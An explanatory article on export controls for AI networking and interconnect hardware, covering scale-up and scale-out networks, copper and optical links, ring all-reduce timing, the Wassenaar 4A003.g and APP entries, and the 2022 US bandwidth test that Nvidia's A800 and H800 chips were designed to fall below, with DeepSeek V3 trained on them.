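# Export controls on AI networking and interconnect hardware

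## AI networking hardware and how export controls work

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign buyers. Since 2022, the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep them from China. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at a time. The chips constantly exchange data over the interconnect, which consists of the cables, switches, adapters and optical parts that link them within a machine or across a data centre. The chip controls have not covered most of this equipment.

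Whether interconnect hardware should stay outside export controls is partly an engineering question, because the effect of controlling it is limited by how much AI systems depend on it.

### Why one chip is not enough

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes (GB). Training also produces a correction for every parameter, and the full set of corrections, called the gradient, occupies another 140 GB. Together they take up 280 GB of the 288 GB of memory that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lists for its current Rubin chip. The training program must also store running records on each parameter and the intermediate results of the calculation, so training the model requires more memory than one chip has.

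A single chip would also be too slow, since a training run that keeps 10,000 chips busy for a month would take one chip more than 800 years. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training creates, cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company needed 2,048 for its 671-billion-parameter V3 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that by June 2025 it had reached the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

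How much data the chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and all the chips then combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. They do this only once per update, but the data is as large as the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers of the model, and each chip sends its intermediate results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer, so the chips have to combine partial results about four times per layer in each round of training. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model split this way across eight chips, which at one stage have to combine about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds. Large training runs use all three methods together.

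### From one chip to another

Because of this difference in traffic, AI data centres connect the same chips with two networks. A scale-up network joins a group of chips in one or a few racks so tightly that they work almost as one machine. A scale-out network joins those groups into a large cluster, at lower speed and over longer distances. Tensor parallelism normally stays inside the scale-up network, while the other methods can cross the scale-out network.

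Within a rack, Nvidia's chips exchange data over NVLink, the company's scale-up network. Data leaves the sending chip through its NVLink ports and travels a short distance over copper to an NVLink switch chip, which directs it to the receiving chip's port. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips this way, so any chip can reach any other at full speed.

If the receiving chip is at the other end of the building, the data first goes to the sending machine's network adapter, a card or chip that puts data into packets for the network. Modern adapters read directly from the AI chip's memory, so the machine's ordinary processor doesn't have to copy the data. The adapter sends an electrical signal to an optical transceiver, a module about the size of a finger that converts the signal into light. The light travels through a glass fibre to a switch, where a second transceiver converts it back into an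 electrical signal. The switch chip reads the address on each packet and sends the packet out through the right port. A third transceiver there converts the signal into light again, and a fourth receives it next to the destination machine's adapter, which writes the data into the receiving chip's memory. In a big cluster, the route crosses several switches, and each additional fibre link adds two more transceivers.

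The scale-out network usually runs on InfiniBand, which was built for supercomputers, or Ethernet, which also links office computers. Ordinary data centres long needed few optical parts because the first switch sat in the same rack as the servers, within reach of copper cables. In AI clusters, that switch has moved to the end of the row, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, so the link from adapter to switch now needs optics, as do the links between switches.

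The two networks differ widely in bandwidth, the amount of data they move per second. Manufacturers often count both directions together, which doubles the figure. Counted this way, Nvidia lists 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for each chip of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 1,800 GB/s for the next generation, Blackwell. A Hopper chip therefore sends 450 GB/s one way. A common network adapter of the same period sends 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) one way, which is 50 GB/s at eight bits to a byte, or a ninth as much. For Rubin, Nvidia's newest specification lists 3,000 GB/s for NVLink (an earlier page listed 3,600) and 450 GB/s for the scale-out network, again counting both directions.

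### Copper, optical modules and co-packaged optics

Copper cables are cheap and rarely fail, but they only work over short distances. Passive copper cables contain no electronics. An electrical link consists of lanes, each carrying data in one direction, and designers have raised total bandwidth mainly by making each lane faster. At higher signalling speeds, the metal and its insulation absorb more of the signal (attenuation), neighbouring lanes interfere with each other more (crosstalk), and part of the signal reflects back at connectors. Circuits at either end can partly correct for these effects, but they use power and add delay.

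At 200 Gb/s per lane, the speed of current equipment, the correction works only over short distances. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, put the reach of passive copper at just under one metre. An August 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*, puts the limit at one or two metres. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) predicts that the reach will fall to tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. This short reach is why Nvidia packs 72 chips into a single rack, with more than 5,000 copper cables that total 3.2 kilometres, according to Kohli and Teissier. Designers could add lanes instead of making each one faster, but the edge of a chip package has limited room. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200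 Gb/s per Lane*, calculate that 1,800 GB/s, counting both directions, already takes 72 lanes, and memory occupies nearly the whole edge.

Optical transceivers cover links from a metre to about two kilometres, distances over which light in a fibre loses very little power. A technician can unplug and replace a faulty one. Their drawback is power consumption, much of it due to the electrical path leading to them. Between the switch chip and a transceiver on the switch's front panel, the signal can lose 22 decibels, by Nvidia's figures, which leaves less than a hundredth of its power. Co-packaged optics shorten this path by putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip or processor, millimetres away. This reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, leaving about 40 per cent of the power.

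| Link at 200 Gb/s per lane | Reach | Energy per bit over the whole link |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable | About 1 metre | 5 picojoules |
| Pluggable optical transceivers | 10 metres to kilometres | 13.5 picojoules |
| Co-packaged optics, current products | Same fibre distances | About 8 picojoules |

The energy figures come from Kohli and Teissier. A picojoule is only a trillionth of a joule, but the total adds up with heavy traffic. A Blackwell chip sending its full 900 GB/s one way would use 36 watts with copper and 97 watts with pluggable transceivers, or 2.6 and 7 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia advertises that co-packaged optics cut power from 30 watts to 9 per interface, a bigger saving than Kohli and Teissier find, but Nvidia sells the product. Co-packaging also has drawbacks, because lasers are sensitive to heat and fail more often than copper, and a broken part inside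 a switch package is much harder to replace than a plug-in module. Nvidia scheduled its first co-packaged InfiniBand switches for early 2026 and the Ethernet versions for the second half of that year.

Silicon photonics is easily confused with co-packaged optics. The term refers to making optical parts on silicon with ordinary chip-making methods, whereas co-packaged optics refers to where the parts sit. Pluggable modules also contain silicon photonics.

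### How long an exchange takes

In data parallelism, the chips must exchange gradients so that each one ends up with the sum of all the chips' gradients. This exchange shows most clearly how much bandwidth matters. The usual method arranges the chips in a ring.

Picture four chips in a circle, each with its own gradient of S bytes, cut into four pieces. At every step each chip sends one piece to its right-hand neighbour, which adds the piece to its own. After three steps each chip holds one quarter of the finished sum. Three further steps pass the finished quarters around the circle until every chip has them all. Each chip has then sent six pieces of S/4 bytes, or 1.5 S. With p chips there are 2(p − 1) steps and each piece is S/p bytes long, so if B is the bandwidth of each chip in one direction, the time is

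T = 2 × (p − 1)/p × S/B, or about 2S/B when p is large.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, S is 140 GB, and each chip has to send about 280 GB. The exchange takes 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of the 400 Gb/s adapter, and 0.62 seconds at 450 GB/s, the one-way speed of NVLink on a Hopper chip. If each of eight chips instead sent its whole gradient to every other chip, each would send 980 GB, compared with 245 GB using the ring. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) reports that Patarasuk and a co-author proved in 2009 that the ring's bandwidth use is optimal, and that the Chinese company Baidu later brought the method into deep learning. This holds when the chips do all the adding, but some newer switch chips do part of it, which reduces the load on the links.

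The number of chips in the ring barely affects how long the exchange takes. The slowest link sets the time, as *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) also concludes. This makes bandwidth an attractive target for a government that wants to slow down a cluster. Halving the bandwidth doubles the exchange time, and the owner cannot offset that by adding chips to the ring.

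A real cluster's pause would differ from 5.6 seconds because the formula leaves out several things, including a fixed delay on every message, regardless of size. A ring of 1,024 chips needs 2,046 sequential steps. If each step added ten microseconds (a round number for illustration), the total delay would be about 0.02 seconds, which is negligible next to 5.6 seconds. For small messages, this delay would take up most of the time, so engineers arrange the chips in a tree, which needs only about 20 steps.

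The formula also assumes that every chip holds the whole model. If eight chips in one machine share the model by tensor parallelism, each has only an eighth of the gradient, or 17.5 GB, to combine with its counterparts in other machines, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 GB/s. But tensor parallelism adds traffic between the eight chips within each layer of the model. In the example from Avesani and colleagues, the chips have 50 megabytes to combine every 1.5 milliseconds, so by the ring formula each sends about 59 GB/s. A 400 Gb/s adapter can carry only 50 GB/s, and the model in the example is tiny by current standards. Using tensor parallelism to relieve the scale-out network therefore requires a fast scale-up network.

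Chips can communicate while they calculate, because they can send the gradient for one layer while they compute the next. DeepSeek runs two batches of work side by side, so that one uses the network while the other uses the arithmetic units. With perfect overlap, a slower link adds no time until communication takes longer than calculation, and then all of the excess adds to the running time. Any limit on bandwidth will therefore slow some jobs a lot and others not at all, depending on how well the software overlaps communication with calculation.

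Some of the communication delay remains in practice. Avesani and colleagues trained a small model by data parallelism on seven machines with one chip each. Seven chips did 4.69 times the work of one, and the share of time spent combining gradients rose from 15 per cent with two chips to 24.5 per cent with seven. Their links ran at only 10 Gb/s, so the percentages are a poor guide to a modern cluster, though the share should still rise as chips are added.

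Bandwidth matters for running models as well as for training them. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, each token (a word or a fragment of one) goes to a few specialised parts of the model, which may sit on different chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one such transfer takes 121 microseconds at a one-way bandwidth of 50 GB/s and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB/s. If nothing else slowed the system down, its output would be capped at 67 tokens per second at the lower bandwidth and about 1,200 at the higher. They stress that the higher figure is theoretical, but the gap is eighteenfold, so real systems could fall well short and still differ noticeably.

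### The five steps of an export control

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most American exports need no licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification*. BIS's *Part 732*, the official guide to the regulations, explains at length how an exporter determines whether a particular sale needs one. The process can be summarised in five steps.

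Export controls start with the control list, the government's catalogue of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. The list describes items mostly by their technical properties. The entry for AI chips, for instance, is based on measures of computing power. A product just below the threshold is outside the entry, even if it can be used in much the same way as one above it.

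The exporter next classifies the product by finding its number on the list, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Companies normally do this themselves, but they can ask BIS for a ruling. A company that gets the number wrong still needs any licence that the correct number requires. A product that no entry describes falls into a residual class called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations.

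Whether an item with that number needs a licence then depends on its destination. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. If the chart has an X where the reason and the country meet, the sale needs a licence unless a written exception covers it.

The government can also require a licence because of what the goods are for, which is an end-use control, or because of who will receive them. These rules apply to everything under the regulations, including EAR99 items, so a network cable that no control list entry mentions can still need a licence if it is going to a forbidden project or a banned company. This lets a government restrict networking parts for one particular supercomputer without restricting every similar part.

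The licensing policy sets how officials judge an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. A change of policy can open or close a market without any change to the control list. In January 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement for certain AI chips bound for China but moved them from presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports.

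### Goods made outside the United States

Factories outside the United States make much of the world's electronics, so US export regulations also cover some goods abroad. American goods stay under the regulations wherever they are, so a dealer in a third country who resells an American switch abroad may need a licence. Under the *de minimis* rule, the regulations also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of the product.

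The remaining way, the foreign direct product rule, does not depend on American parts. It covers goods made abroad directly from certain American technology or software, and goods made in a foreign plant if the plant or a major component of it is the product of American technology. For example, a chip from an Asian factory may fall under the rule because of the tools used to make it.

The foreign direct product rule comes in several versions. BIS applies the national security version only if the product fits a stated description and the destination is on a stated list of countries. Another version, for certain companies on the government's list of restricted buyers, depends partly on what the seller knows about where the product will end up, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*. A foreign product that comes under the regulations does not automatically need a licence;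 the exporter still has to go through the other steps. The rule also depends on American technology being used somewhere in the supply chain. It does not cover a switch that a Chinese company designs with Chinese software and makes on Chinese machines, so it applies to fewer products as other countries learn to do without American tools.

### Import bans and tariffs

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, usually to deny a foreign buyer some capability, while import bans restrict what enters it, often to keep equipment the government distrusts out of its own networks. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Such a ban would not limit how many of these modules Chinese data centres could buy, and the cost would fall first on American buyers, the largest customers for China's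 optical hardware.

A tariff is a tax on imports, so the goods still come in but the importer pays more for them. In January 2026, the United States eased its export controls on certain advanced chips for China and put a tariff on imports of the same kind of chip, with exceptions for American data centres and start-ups, as JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) describes. The two measures are compatible because the export controls govern what China may have, while the tariff was meant partly to encourage manufacturing in the United States.

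Export control law already provides the means to restrict switches, cables and optical modules, and it can reach foreign factories. Whether governments should restrict this equipment as they restrict AI chips is less clear. A slow network can waste a good part of an expensive cluster, and adding chips does not shorten the time needed to exchange data around a ring. But engineers can hide some of the delay in software, every kind of data centre uses Ethernet switches and transceivers, and a buyer refused by one country may find a seller in another.

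## The international control on links between computers

One existing export control on interconnect predates the controls on AI chips by more than twenty years. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus on a common list of arms and dual-use goods. Each member enforces the list through its own law. Entry 4A003.g covers equipment for combining the performance of computers over fast external links.

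A distributor of Nvidia's switches lists them as lightly controlled telecommunications equipment, although their speeds are many times the limit in 4A003.g and the text of that entry could describe the network in an AI cluster. This is because of the entry's wording, its exclusions and the notes around it.

### What the entry covers

The entry covers equipment "specially designed for aggregating the performance of" digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 GB/s in one direction per link. The wording is the same, apart from one verb ending, in the British government's *Dual-Use List* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, and in the US list as it stood on 12 August 2026, in eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* (2026).

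The limit of 2.0 GB/s, or 16 Gb/s, applies to each link rather than to the equipment's total capacity. A switch with a thousand links at 15 Gb/s would therefore fall below the limit, while one with two links at 25 Gb/s would exceed it.

A note to the entry excludes internal connections, such as the circuit board that joins a machine's parts, and passive equipment, which would include a plain copper cable. It also excludes "network access controllers" and "communications channel controllers", two terms that are important for AI networks.

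The United States controls 4A003.g equipment for two reasons, national security and anti-terrorism, which have separate columns in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*. China is marked in the national security column that applies to this equipment, so an American company needs a licence to send it there. Two exceptions to the licence requirement are available for this equipment, one for shipments worth up to $5,000 and one for a group of friendlier countries, but neither extends to China.

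The US list has a stricter paragraph for 4A003.g equipment that also meets the limits for AI computers. Those limits depend on the chips inside, so a switch without an advanced AI chip stays under the ordinary entry.

### How the limit changed

Until April 2001 the limit was 80 megabytes per second. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2000 to raise it to 1.25 GB/s, almost sixteen times as much. The Federal Register (2001) cites "rapid technological advances and controllability factors" as the American reasons for adopting the change. Controllability is roughly whether governments can still track a product once many companies make and sell it. Equipment between the old and new limits moved to entry 4A994, which has only anti-terrorism controls and still covers links above 80 megabytes per second.

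The 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US list, contains the new limit and an exception for civilian users. The exception let exporters send certain national security items without a licence to civilian buyers in countries that included China, provided the use was also civilian. The 2008 edition has the same limit and exception, so in those years a Chinese university or telephone company could have bought 4A003.g equipment from an American seller without a licence. BIS abolished the exception in 2020, so the control is now stricter for civilian buyers in China than it was in 2008, even though the speed limit is higher.

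Wassenaar members also narrowed the description of the equipment at some point after 2008. The older text covered anything specially designed to connect computers externally, or to connect "associated equipment", above the speed limit. The present text has a higher speed limit and covers only equipment specially designed to combine the computers' performance. A switch that connects office computers to a file server fits the older description but not the present one.

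### Switches at twelve times the limit

In 2023 PNY, a distributor of Nvidia products, published a list of Nvidia's networking equipment with a US classification number beside most items. PNY lists two InfiniBand switches, one with 40 ports and one with 800, as 5A991. Both run at 200 Gb/s per port, or 25 GB/s in each direction, which is more than twelve times the limit in 4A003.g.

| Switch port on PNY's list | One-way speed | Multiple of the 2.0 GB/s limit |
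|---|---|---|
| 25 Gb/s Ethernet | 3.1 GB/s | 1.6 |
| 100 Gb/s Ethernet | 12.5 GB/s | 6.3 |
| 200 Gb/s InfiniBand | 25 GB/s | 12.5 |
| 400 Gb/s Ethernet | 50 GB/s | 25 |

Every Ethernet switch in the table is also classified under 5A991, the entry for telecommunications equipment that the stricter entry, 5A001, does not cover. The 2001 version, in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 5 (Part 1)* (2001), was broad enough to include packet switches and routers with network ports above 33 megabits per second, a speed that a home internet connection can now exceed. Its only reason for control was anti-terrorism.

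China has no mark in the anti-terrorism column, so an American company can ship a 5A991 switch there without a licence unless the rules on end uses or restricted buyers apply. One of those rules concerns supercomputers, but a switch's speed does not trigger it.

PNY's export classifications for network adapters also have little to do with speed. PNY classifies some versions under 5A991 and others under 5A002, an entry for encryption products. One 25 Gb/s adapter is under 5A002, while a 200 Gb/s adapter from the same series is under 5A991, probably because only the slower card contains encryption hardware.

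A distributor's list is weak evidence of what the law requires. Nvidia's online tool lists classification numbers by part, but the company describes these as its own classifications, supplied for information only and without warranty. PNY's list shows how the trade classified these products in 2023, but a ruling from BIS would be needed to settle whether those classifications were correct.

### Why the entry may not apply

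The exclusions largely explain how the control treats adapters. The British list defines a communications channel controller as a physical interface that controls the flow of digital information, and describes it as an assembly that can go into a computer to give it access to communications. A modern network adapter easily fits this definition.

The definition of a network access controller describes an interface to an older kind of network, in which machines share a common medium, all at the same speed, and take turns to transmit by passing a token or by listening for a free moment. The interface picks out the packets addressed to it. Early Ethernet worked this way, with many computers on one cable. In a modern data centre, each adapter has its own link to a switch and doesn't have to wait for a shared cable. Older US lists avoided such difficulties, at least for the lightly controlled entry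 4A994. Under a note in the 2001 and 2008 editions, officials evaluated interfaces to a local area network, which joins computers in one building or site, as network access controllers.

A switch is harder to fit into either definition. It is the equipment at the other end of the link, so it is not an assembly that goes into a computer to connect it to the network. Its ports may contain such controllers, but that hardly makes the whole switch a controller.

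Two notes to the computer chapter offer another explanation. Under the first, computers and related equipment that perform telecommunications or local area network functions "must also be evaluated" against the telecommunications chapter. The second refers readers to that chapter for computer equipment that serves telecommunications systems. An Ethernet switch performs network functions, and the telecommunications chapter has had an entry that names packet switches, so an exporter could reasonably check only that chapter. But the word "also", read literally, adds a second test without removing the first, so a switch that met every condition of 4A003.g would remain under that entry.

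The control's scope probably depends mostly on the words "specially designed". A company that makes Ethernet switches for banks, telephone networks and web hosting can argue that it did not specially design them to combine computers' performance, even if some customers use them that way. American regulations define the term at length. Broadly, the test is whether development gave the product properties peculiarly responsible for the function in the entry. The British list does not mark the phrase as a defined term, so two members of the Arrangement could apply the same wording differently.

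The same argument is less convincing for InfiniBand, which was designed to make the many machines in a supercomputer work on one problem. It is weaker still for switches that do some of the computation themselves, by doing part of the addition when AI chips combine their gradients. If BIS wanted to apply 4A003.g to AI networks, these products would be the obvious place to start, and it might only need to reinterpret the existing entry.

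The wording of the entry, the speed of the ports and PNY's numbers are documented, but the explanation for the gap between them is inferred from the text.

### Newer switches and NVLink

PNY's InfiniBand switches stop at 200 Gb/s per port, while Nvidia also sells 400 and 800 Gb/s models. Faster ports alone should not change the classification, because the 200 Gb/s models already exceed the only speed limit in 4A003.g and still fall outside the entry. New functions could change the classification, as encryption does for adapters. The same reasoning applies to newer Ethernet switches.

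NVLink does not resemble a local area network. Under another note to the computer chapter, units that directly connect the buses or channels of central processors or main memory do not count as telecommunications equipment. The note does not match NVLink exactly, because NVLink connects AI chips rather than central processors, but it carries data between the chips' memories in a similar way. An exporter would therefore find it harder to place an NVLink switch in the telecommunications chapter than to place an Ethernet switch there.

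The classification might depend on what counts as one computer. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, each of a chip's 18 NVLink connections carries 25 GB/s in each direction, well above the limit. Inside a machine with eight chips, these links are internal and the exclusion applies. Nvidia's NVL72 rack is less clear, because its 72 chips sit in separate trays, each with its own central processors. If the rack is a single computer, its NVLink switches are internal equipment. If each tray is a computer, the switches provide external connections whose main purpose is to combine the trays' performance, which is close to the wording of 4A003.g.

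### Adjusted peak performance

The control list has a separate way of limiting large computers, and it too depends on how the processors are joined. Entry 4A003.b covers digital computers whose adjusted peak performance (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. A teraflops is a trillion calculations per second on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with fractions. The British list gives the formula:

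APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the highest rate at which a processor can add and multiply numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which have built-in instructions for working on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others.

A processor that completes 30,000 such operations per cycle and runs at two billion cycles per second (round numbers for illustration) has a rate of 60 teraflops. If it is not a vector processor, its APP is 0.3 × 60, or 18 weighted teraflops. A computer with four of them has an APP of 72, just over the limit.

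Exporters must add the processors together if, and only if, the processors work at the same time, share memory and have a special design for combining performance. Sharing memory means that any processor can reach any location in the system's memory through hardware alone. Exporters must not add processors that are joined by a local area network, a wide area network or any other connection that relies on software to communicate. If the owner connects the example processors by Ethernet instead, each counts separately at 18, whether there are four of them or 10,000.

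An AI cluster can therefore have enormous computing power without counting as one large computer under the rule. Chips joined by NVLink may well meet the test for shared memory, and the rule would then count a whole rack as one computer. It would still count each rack separately, because the racks are connected by InfiniBand or Ethernet.

This makes the treatment of switches more important. If the links inside a rack turn its chips into one computer, the limit on APP applies to the whole rack. If fast links join separate computers, 4A003.g could apply. If a scale-out network uses switches classified under 5A991, neither provision limits the size of the cluster.

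APP also measures the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. It was meant for scientific supercomputers, which need 64-bit precision for work such as weather simulation. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it trains a model. The American controls on AI chips use another measure, total processing performance, which also counts operations on shorter numbers.

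Governments have kept the APP limit up to date. It was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2008. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) raised it from 12.5 to 16 to keep pace with better processors, after a report to Congress that American law required before such a change. The limit is now 70, which is 93 times the 2008 figure. Over the same period, the limit on links has risen only from 1.25 to 2.0 GB/s, while data-centre ports have become far faster. If 4A003.g had applied to every fast switch, manufacturers would have had good reason to press for a higher limit. The small increase is therefore indirect evidence, which suggests that few of them needed licences under it.

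### The end of speed limits in telecommunications

The telecommunications chapter once had speed limits, defined by "digital transfer rate". By July 2001, the national security entry for finished equipment, 5A001, no longer limited how much data the equipment could carry. It covered features such as radiation resistance, underwater communication and certain military-style radio techniques. The 2001 Export Administration Regulations still had a limit of 1.5 Gb/s for specialised tools and software for developing transmission and switching equipment. An American company could sell a faster switch to China without a licence under 5A001, but the software for developing one came under national security controls.

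A similar limit on technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing or making a product, had reached 560 Gb/s by 2017, less than the combined speed of three 200 Gb/s ports. BIS removed the limit that year, following a decision by Wassenaar members in December 2016, on the ground that the technology was "broadly available in all leading technology countries". It dropped controls on certain optical transmission equipment and technology for the same reason. BIS had received about 100 licence applications in the previous year under the part of the list that contained the limit. Most also involved other controlled items, so BIS expected the removal to save only about five applications a year.

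Anyone who now proposes a speed limit on switches has to answer the argument from foreign availability, which is that buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not restrict it. One possible answer is that the 2017 decision concerned telecommunications technology in general, and that fewer companies make the fastest switches for AI clusters. Whether that is true depends on the current market, including what Chinese manufacturers can make.

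A new limit in the Wassenaar list would also need the agreement of every member, including Russia. For some other technologies, governments have recently avoided this requirement by putting the same control into their national laws. Britain and the United States did this for quantum computers. The British list marks 4A003 with a W, for Wassenaar, but its entry for quantum computers has no such mark, and the thresholds, which start at 34 quantum bits, are identical to those in the American list. The two countries could control switches in the same way.

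## The 2022 limit on chip bandwidth and its removal

For about a year, US export controls on AI chips included an interconnect bandwidth test. Under the rule BIS announced on 7 October 2022, the new control covered an AI chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market with the same AI computing power but slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them. BIS dropped the test in October 2023.

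People who think interconnect is not worth controlling can cite this episode, but so can people who want a tighter control.

### Two conditions, both required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created 3A090, the classification number for advanced AI chips that met two conditions.

One condition was computing power, measured as the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The result had to be 4,800 or more. A chip met this condition if it performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

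The other condition was a total data transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s over all the chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions but excluding traffic to and from volatile memory, such as the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI chip. The test therefore measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, adapters and processors. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that rate, so a seller could not avoid it with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

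Both limits are just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip before the H100, and BIS seems to have set them with that chip in mind. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s.

A chip that met both conditions needed a licence for China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. A chip that failed either condition was outside 3A090 and usually fell under a lighter entry, 3A991.p, which covered chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of data transfer. That entry had only anti-terrorism controls, so an exporter could generally ship the chip to China without a licence.

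### Why bandwidth was in the rule

BIS wanted to limit China's ability to build AI systems and supercomputers for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. Slow links between chips limit a large cluster far more than they limit a customer using one or a few chips. So in theory, a bandwidth test lets a government restrict large training runs while leaving smaller uses alone.

BIS described a similar aim a year later, when it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining controlled chips in large numbers. It wanted to prevent the training of the largest models "while allowing AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

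The test also kept high-end gaming cards out of the controls. Some of them had enough computing power to qualify, but their links were far too slow.

The 2022 limit did not cover network switches. A switch chip moves a lot of data but does very little arithmetic, so it would fall below the threshold for computing power. One company asked BIS how to classify a router or switch component that did meet the thresholds. BIS replied that it had not meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment, and that it "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4", the computer chapter of the control list.

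That chapter also contains 4A003.g, the much older limit on links between computers. BIS was answering a question about the new entries, so its reply is not a ruling on 4A003.g, but it is still good official support for the industry's practice of treating fast switches as telecommunications equipment. The only other support for that practice is a distributor's list and a reading of the notes.

### The A800 and H800

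The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below one threshold, and it chose bandwidth. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. For the H800, Nvidia cut the H100's 900 GB/s to 400, as Zhao and colleagues confirm. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit calculations, which AI hardly uses.

| Chip | Computing score (limit 4,800) | NVLink, both directions | NVLink, one direction | Under 3A090 in 2022? |
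|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No |

The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for computing power. Nvidia set the bandwidth between H800s at 400 GB/s, well below the 600 GB/s limit, partly because the rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs. A Hopper chip's connection to the rest of its machine adds as much as 128 GB/s, which brings the H800's total to 528 GB/s.

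By the ring formula, each chip in a large ring has to send about 280 GB to combine the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model. This takes 1.4 seconds at the H800's one-way speed of 200 GB/s, compared with 0.62 seconds on an H100. The bandwidth cut therefore makes an exchange limited by NVLink take 2.25 times as long.

But that applies only inside one machine, which usually holds eight chips in this generation. Between machines, an H800 could use the same network adapters as an H100. A ring that runs through 400 Gb/s adapters therefore takes 5.6 seconds with either chip.

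The rule was aimed at large training runs, yet the chips sold to China could still use the scale-out network at full speed, and that network is the main difference between a large cluster and a small one. The bandwidth cut did matter for tensor parallelism, which depends on a fast scale-up network. A team with H800s had to accept slower tensor parallelism or find a way to do without it.

### How DeepSeek used the H800

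DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek (2024), the model's technical report, gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. The main stage of training, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens, took all but 124,000 of those hours. On DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

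The report prices the run at $5.576 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. That figure covers one successful run and excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is a poor measure of the cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek's engineers made several choices to reduce communication or hide it:

- They trained without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. This was possible because they had cut the model's memory use enough to split it in other ways.
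- They limited how far each token could travel. In V3, each token goes to eight of 256 specialised parts of the model (experts), plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek allowed those eight experts to sit on at most four machines. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each machine over InfiniBand, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers and returned the results as 16-bit numbers, which is a quarter less data than using 16 bits both ways.
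- They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to overlap communication with calculation.

DualPipe mattered most for the traffic between machines. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the calculation, so without overlap the chips would have spent around half their time waiting. It reported that DualPipe overlapped nearly all of the communication with calculation. However, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15 per cent) to manage the communication, which left fewer for calculation.

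### What the DeepSeek run proves about the limit

DeepSeek's run shows that a capable team could train a competitive model on chips that passed the 2022 test. That is a serious failure for a rule meant to keep China from training advanced models.

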